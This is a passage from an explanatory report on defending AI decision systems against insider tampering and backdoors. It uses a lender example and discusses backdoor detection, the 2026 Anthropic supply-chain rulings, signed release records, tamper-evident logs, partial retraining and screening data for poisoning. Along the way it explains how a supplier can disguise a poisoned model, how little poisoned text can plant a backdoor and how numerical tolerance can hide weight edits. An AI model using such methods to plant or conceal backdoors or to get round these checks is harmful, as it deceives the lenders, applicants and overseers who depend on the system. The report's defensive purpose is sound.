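| Mystery shopping, generated pictures | 26 | 26 |
| ModelDiff, another way to compare models | 28 | 25 |
| K-Arm, which searches for a small trigger patch | 14 | 14 |

Without the extra training, mystery shopping with ordinary pictures got 26 right in each collection. An authority can ask for the extra training in its order, which most auditors cannot do. K-Arm's failure is unsurprising, since these backdoors have no patch for it to find.

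A supplier that knows the method can disguise a poisoned model by first training a clean one and then teaching the poisoned model to imitate its numbers on ordinary pictures. Berta and colleagues simulated such a supplier. They calibrated the method on 180 models and tested it on 25 clean and 25 poisoned others, with 15 of the poisoned models disguised this way. The method classified 43 of the 50 correctly with generated pictures, but only 37 with ordinary ones. The disguise works on the kind of pictures used to train it, so an examiner does better with unusual ones.

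The results come from small image classifiers and varied with the task. On a collection of faces, the generated pictures were almost useless, with 15 of 28 correct, compared with 24 of 28 for pictures from the training data. A model can also look suspicious because its supplier cut the training short to save money, which also breaches the order but isn't a backdoor.

The whole procedure costs about 100 times as much as training one model, but the authority can reuse its reference models for as long as the task stays secret. The authority cannot use the method on a supplier that trains with private data, because it could not build comparable models without that data.

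The most serious limitation is that the authority tests the supplier's service, not the model that a real customer received. If a supplier tampers with one order in 100, the authority would need to make about 300 purchases for a 95% chance of catching it, even with a perfect test. If the supplier rigs the lender's scoring model to favour one broker, a mystery shopper whose data don't include that broker will never catch it. To detect this, the lender would have to order a second copy of its model under another name, with the same data, and compare the two.

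### The Anthropic supply-chain rulings

A buyer may distrust a supplier just because it can change the product, even if it has done nothing in secret. In 2026, two US courts considered whether the government could exclude Anthropic on such grounds. The US defence department, now called the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

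Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California tested that claim against evidence. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that nothing in the government's record explained how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it hands a finished model to the department or a contractor and can't afterwards see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Any change requires a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining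 argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

These facts rule out remote interference, but a supplier could still build in a backdoor before delivery, and the buyer's tests might miss it. That doubt applies equally to every supplier of a large model, so it can't justify singling out Anthropic. The court also noted that on 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". On 27 August the court set the designation aside, finding among other things that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

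A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the outcome depended largely on the wording:

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest form of harm | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
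| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training restrictions into it. The department could reasonably fear that the company would do so again to block tasks the department considered necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also found that a dispute over contract terms, not the company's public advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

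Anthropic had argued that the law is aimed at sabotage and other malicious acts. At the hearing in May, its lawyer said that a department unhappy with the model could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, agreed that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could also apply to any company able to update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

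The government's argument does not depend on the supplier acting secretly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised the Californian decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair concern for any buyer, including a lender whose payslip reader might refuse certain documents after an update. But a buyer can read an announced restriction and reject it. The majority's test measures how much influence a supplier has. Nearly every AI supplier has some, so the test gives little help in finding one that has used its influence secretly.

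The appeals ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the request appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

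## Controls that make insider tampering harder

Thirty-six people could edit the lender's broker table, nobody reviewed their edits, and the database kept no old values. The lender can fix all three weaknesses, but each control takes staff time and slows down honest work, so the lender should fix the most serious ones first.

### Access and separation of duties

Under a policy of least access, people can change only what their current job requires. The lender could cut the number of people who can edit the table from 36 to three and let a program recalculate each broker's default rate from the repayment records. The three would then edit the table only in unusual cases, such as when two brokers merge. This stops insiders who would take an easy opportunity but wouldn't break into a colleague's account. It also leaves investigators with three accounts to examine instead of 36.

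The main drawback is delay, because a genuine error may stay in the table while the three are away. Many organisations keep an emergency account for such cases. The lender should make access to that account expire after a few hours and have every use trigger an alert to somebody outside the team. Least access tends to fail gradually, as people change jobs and keep their old permissions, so the lender should check the actual permission settings at least twice a year.

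Separation of duties means that no single person can both make a change and hide it. At the lender, each of the three administrators can replace the model file and delete the log entry about it. The lender could put one of them in charge of the logs and the other two in charge of installing models, but then nobody could fill in for the first. Sending a copy of every log entry to an outside company's server, on which no administrator has an account, would probably be cheaper. Separation of duties stops an administrator who acts alone, but not two who work together or a manager who can order a subordinate to help.

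### Approval with a real review

Requiring a second person to approve changes is an old defence against fraud. CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, warns that a knowledgeable programmer could secretly alter code to get around its controls. It treats paper records such as change approvals, which a system administrator can't delete, as a key safeguard against employee fraud.

The approval gives little protection if the second person can't judge the change, as with Two Sigma's tickets, or depends on the first. According to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*, the employee or the employee's direct reports had developed the 14 models altered at Two Sigma. A direct report would have been a poor reviewer. Guidance that FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer, applied to banks until this year recommended that model validators have no stake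 in the result and have explicit authority to challenge developers. It also noted that users are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. For example, sales staff who earn a bonus for each loan would be unlikely to complain that one broker's default rate looked too low.

Reviewers also need enough time. Somebody who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, warned in November 2026 that high-volume approvals can undermine human oversight of AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The lender can avoid this problem with the broker table because, although the quarterly recalculation may change all 2,000 figures, the reviewer needs to read only those that differ from what the program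 calculated. Reviewing ten such figures at 20 minutes each would take less than half a day.

Even an imperfect reviewer is useful against an insider who has to act repeatedly. If the reviewer notices a false figure 60% of the time, and the insider must submit it after each of four recalculations, the chance of catching the insider at least once would be 97% (1 − 0.4⁴) if the reviews were independent. The real chance is lower, because a reviewer who has accepted an explanation once will probably accept it again. Using a different reviewer each quarter would help. The lender can also test reviewers with an occasional false request, provided the reviewers know that such tests take place.

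### Logs that reveal deletions

A log is weak evidence if the people whose actions it records can rewrite it. One solution is to link the entries, so that the hash stored with each entry depends on both that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

A real log would use a function such as SHA-256 for H. Suppose instead that H multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds a number representing the entry and keeps the last three digits. The number for "broker 417 to 1%" is 4171, and the chain starts at 100. The first hash in the table is 756, the last three digits of 37 × 100 + 3056.

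| Entry | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes "8%" | Hash if entry 2 disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broker 305 to 6% | 756 | 756 | 756 |
| 2. Broker 417 to 1% | 143 | 150 | |
| 3. Broker 122 to 5% | 516 | 775 | 197 |
| 4. Broker 680 to 9% | 901 | 484 | 098 |

If an administrator changes the second entry to "8%" but leaves the stored hashes alone, the entry hashes to 150 while the log still contains 143. The administrator can recalculate every later hash to make the log consistent, but it then ends in 484 instead of 901. If the administrator deletes the entry, the log ends in 098. Anyone who kept the original final hash can see that the log has changed. With this simple formula, the administrator could easily invent a false entry that also hashes to 143. Nobody has published a practical way to invent such an entry with SHA-256.

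The method works only if somebody outside the administrators' control holds the latest hash. If the lender sends it to an outside auditor once a day, an administrator can still rewrite that day's entries. Sending it after every entry prevents this and sends very little extra data, since a hash is so short. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage where data can be written once but never changed.

Linked hashes can't reveal an entry that the system never made, and someone who edits the database files directly may leave no entry. To detect such a change, the lender can apply every logged edit to last quarter's broker table and compare the result with the current table. If the favoured broker's figure is 1% in the current table but 8% in the reconstructed one, somebody has made a change without logging it.

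### Signing a checkpoint

A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who approved it. In RSA, one of the older signature methods, the signer keeps a number d secret and publishes two others, e and n. If m is the hash, the signature is

s = mᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that sᵉ mod n equals m.

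Suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the hash is 5, the signature is 14, because 5⁷ = 78,125 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. To check it, a colleague calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. If somebody replaces the file with one whose hash is 6, the old signature no longer matches. A real n has more than 600 digits, and there is no publicly known practical way to work out d from e and n.

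The lender should sign a short release record that covers everything used to make the model, as well as the weights:

| Line in the release record | Tampering it can expose |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | An administrator installs a different model |
| Hash of the training data and labels | Someone relabels loans after the data check |
| Version of the training and feature code | Someone trains the model with unreviewed code |
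| Random starting number, and who chose it | An insider picks a number that hides a backdoor |
| Hashes of the broker table, threshold and prompt | Someone edits one of these after release |
| Test results, approver and date | Someone releases a model that failed its tests |

The approver signs the hash of this record. Changing any line changes the hash and invalidates the signature, so the signature ties the checkpoint to its data, code and approver. When the server loads the model, it should check the signature and recalculate the hashes of the files it will use. If the signature is invalid or any hash differs from the record, the server should not start.

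The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models. The signer lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list, using either a long-lasting key or a temporary one linked to a work account. The signature shows who signed which files, but not how the files were made, which SLSA, a standard for software provenance, covers. At SLSA's second build level, the build system generates and signs a record of how it made the product. At the third, it also keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it runs, which matters more when one of them may be an insider. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, but a training run can be treated as a build with the dataset as one of its inputs. The appliedAI Institute recommends giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that a colleague can later reconstruct how a model was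 made.

Model signing takes some engineering to set up, and the lender then has to protect the keys. Signing stops an administrator from swapping files, but it doesn't help if an approver signs without checking. Somebody could also reinstall an old model with a valid signature, so the server should accept only the currently approved version. If an administrator can turn off the signature check, the lender needs an alert that tells someone else when that happens.

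### Repeating part of the training

A signed record could still be false, because an insider might list the approved data but train on something else, or edit the weights before anyone signs them. The lender can check by having another team repeat the training with the recorded data, code and random numbers, which may take only minutes for a small scoring model. If that team uses the same software on the same type of machine, it can often reproduce the weights exactly.

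The payslip reader is much larger. Suppose it has 7 billion parameters and each fine-tuning run takes 3,000 steps. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that full provenance may require saving the state of the model at every step, but warn that storage would become a serious bottleneck. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the weights takes 14 GB, so 3,000 copies would take 42 TB. Saving one copy every 100 steps reduces this to 420 GB. To restart training from a copy, the lender also needs to save the training program's running averages, which can increase the total about fivefold, to 2.1 TB.

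These copies divide the run into 30 segments. An auditor can start from one saved copy, repeat the next 100 steps and compare the result with the following copy. Repeating three segments costs a tenth of the original training. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance of including a tampered segment is:

| Segments with tampering | Chance that three checks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 10% |
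| 10 of 30 | 72% |
| 20 of 30 | 97% |

An insider who edits the finished weights affects only the last segment, so the auditor should always repeat that one, along with any in which the weights changed unusually. The auditor should choose which other segments to repeat only after the training team has handed over the hashes of all the saved copies. Otherwise an insider could tamper with segments that nobody planned to check. Repeating all 30 segments takes as much computation as the original training but less time, because 30 machines can work on them at once.

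Repeating the same training can give slightly different results even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,000.4 rounds down at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and training involves trillions of additions. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences, and an insider can hide changes within that allowance. If each weight may differ by 0.0001 per segment, an insider could change a weight by 0.003 over 30 segments. Using identical machines and software settings reduces the allowance needed, but it can slow training. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research into training that always gives the same result.

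Secrecy is a further obstacle when the model comes from a supplier. The auditor needs the training data and code, which the supplier may regard as its most valuable secrets, and the data may include other customers' payslips. The auditor could work on the supplier's machines, but would then have to trust that no one there had tampered with the audit.

Repeating the training as declared detects undeclared data, altered code and edited weights, but not poisoned examples in the declared dataset, because the repeated run would learn the same backdoor from them.

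### Screening the training data

The lender can compare its loan labels with the repayment records, but a company that trains on text from the internet has no such records and must rely on filters. Banerjee and Aarne show how accurate those filters would need to be. They cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to create a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need to supply 287 million tokens for the same amount to get through. That is only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set. Research from 2026 found that even a filter with detailed information about the attack can miss poisoned examples.

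An insider may avoid the filter by adding examples after it has run. The lender should hash the data as it leaves the filter and check the hash when training starts. The lender can also plant known bad examples to test the filter, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. If the lender mislabels 20 loans in a test copy and the filter finds all 20, the lender can be 95% confident that the filter catches at least 86% of such errors.

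Keeping the details of the filter secret makes it harder to evade. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work so that no team knows the whole filter, but they acknowledge that this reduces productivity and gives more power to the few people who still know all of it.

### Departures, pay and reporting

When somebody leaves, the lender should close their accounts the same day and replace any shared passwords they knew. It should also review their recent changes and test how the system behaves on future dates. These steps take a few hours per departure. They work less well against people who planned ahead, because they may have tampered with the system years earlier or created a second account.

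Carlton Fields suggests that the risk of tampering at firms like Two Sigma is greatest where pay could encourage it. In the simplified trading example, a modeller with a 10% bonus would gain $16,000 from the altered model's apparent profit of $160,000. If a separate team calculated the bonus using the approved parameter, the change would earn the modeller nothing. Deferring part of the bonus for several years gives the firm time to discover manipulation but makes the job less attractive to honest staff. Model reviewers need suitable incentives too, and the FDIC guidance suggested linking their pay to the quality of their reviews.

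Technical controls are weakest against executives, who can order exceptions to them. The lender should therefore let staff report concerns directly to independent board members, anonymously if they wish, and should never restrict their right to contact a regulator. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so whoever receives them should check the facts before naming anyone. A reporting channel also fails if nobody acts on the reports. At Two Sigma, according to Carlton Fields, employees had taken their concerns about the parameters to senior management.

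The lender should record what people do to the decision system and tell them what it records, but it should not scan their private messages for signs of disloyalty. Scanning messages invades privacy and may discourage the reports that the lender most needs, because people who think their employer reads everything are less likely to describe a manager's misconduct. It would also produce many false alarms. Fifty insiders working 250 days a year give the software 12,500 staff-days to assess, and wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce 125 false alarms a year. Too many alarms make the people who read them careless. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) warns of a similar problem with alerts about borrowers, where false alarms and growing queues can lead managers to treat serious warnings as background noise.

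### What the rules require

US bank guidance on model risk now covers insider tampering in less detail than it once did. The 2011 version, which the FDIC later adopted, recommended controls so that only approved parties could alter a model's code and all changes were logged and open to audit. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which omits this recommendation. SR 26-2 keeps the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. It also mentions conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

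SR 26-2 would cover only part of the lender's system, even if the lender were a bank. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the lender's 124,000 loans a year, at $10,000 each, total $1.24 billion. It excludes generative AI, such as the payslip reader, and simple rule-based software, which probably includes the exception list. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the regulator's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

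Legal 500 points out that leaving generative AI out of the guidance doesn't exempt it from other rules. For instance, when US law requires a lender to explain a refusal, the lender must give the specific main reasons. If someone has secretly raised a broker's default rate, the explanation sent to the applicant may be false.

The OCC's framework of November 2026 fills part of the gap for generative AI and AI agents. It covers data and model poisoning, as well as keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that merely naming a human reviewer may not count as meaningful oversight. But the framework is for the OCC's examiners and creates no new requirements. Nonbank lenders are more likely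 to deal with state examiners, who may ask for records of recent changes to their software platforms, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*.

The EU's AI Act will be binding, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed its rules for high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules will apply to the lender's type of system from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, and to high-risk systems in the Act's other main category from 2 August 2028.

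The Act's logging rules won't be enough to catch a careful insider. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but does not require protection against edits to the record. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, although financial institutions have a separate provision. The tampering at Two Sigma lasted 21 months, so a firm that kept its logs for only six months would have lost the first 15 months of evidence.

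The security rules in Article 15 cover data and model poisoning, but the passage quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them. It is unclear whether that includes an employee with a valid password. The lender should protect itself against both outsiders and employees, since they may use the same method and cause the same harm.

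### The proposals in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne's report makes four recommendations to the US government, aimed at companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models:

- **Test attacks:** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and specialist firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the tests could become compulsory for some federal contractors.
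- **Security standards:** NIST would publish voluntary standards at three levels. The first would protect against disgruntled employees and criminal groups with up to $1 million, and the third against states willing to spend nearly $1 billion.
- **Information sharing:** A new centre would let AI companies and security agencies exchange warnings, with legal protection for companies that disclose attacks.
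- **Research:** Government research agencies would hire three managers to run programmes on detecting tampered models, securing infrastructure and safely using models that nobody fully trusts.

The test attacks look most valuable, because a control that seems sound in theory may fail when a skilled person tries to get around it. Their main weakness is that equipment built for the exercise may lack the real system's old passwords and informal exceptions, as Banerjee and Aarne partly concede. The proposed standards would be useful well beyond AI companies, since they would cover data provenance, approval by several people and checks that the model in use matches the signed one. But grading protection by the attacker's budget doesn't suit insider threats, because insiders already have access that an outsider might spend millions to obtain.

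The report gives direct edits to a model's weights too low a priority. It does so on the grounds that crude edits leave obvious signs, such as a sudden drop in performance, but Microsoft's Lazarus attack has since shown that a direct edit can avoid such a drop. Companies should therefore rely on signatures and comparisons with trusted copies instead of waiting for test scores to fall. The report also warns that executives can override security controls, but none of its four recommendations would protect employees who report such overrides.

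### A minimum set for the lender

The lender can't introduce everything at once. In order of value, it should start with these:

| Control | What it would have done in this case | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep every version of every item on the list, with linked logs on an outside server | Shown when the broker's figure changed and which account changed it | Somebody uses a colleague's account |
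| 2. Let a program calculate the broker table, with an independent analyst approving exceptions | Blocked the change from 8% to 1%, or left a written request for it | Two people work together |
| 3. Close leavers' accounts the same day and open a reporting channel to independent directors | Given a worried colleague somewhere safe to go | Nobody notices, or nobody trusts the channel |
| 4. Compare all labels with repayment records before each training run | Caught ten defaults marked as repaid | Someone has falsified the repayment records |
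| 5. Sign a release record and check it whenever the system loads | Stopped an administrator from swapping the model | The approver signs without checking |
| 6. Have another team retrain the scoring model before release | Exposed weights edited before approval | The recorded data contain poisoned examples |

Keeping old versions comes first because it takes little effort and makes every other control easier to check. The second control fixes the lender's weakest point. The third and fourth need little more than a clear procedure and a short program, while the last two take substantial engineering work. Repeating the payslip reader's training can wait until these are in place.

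The chief executive could still cancel any of these controls. The independent directors should therefore hold the contract for the outside log server, and the server should alert them directly if the lender's system stops sending entries.
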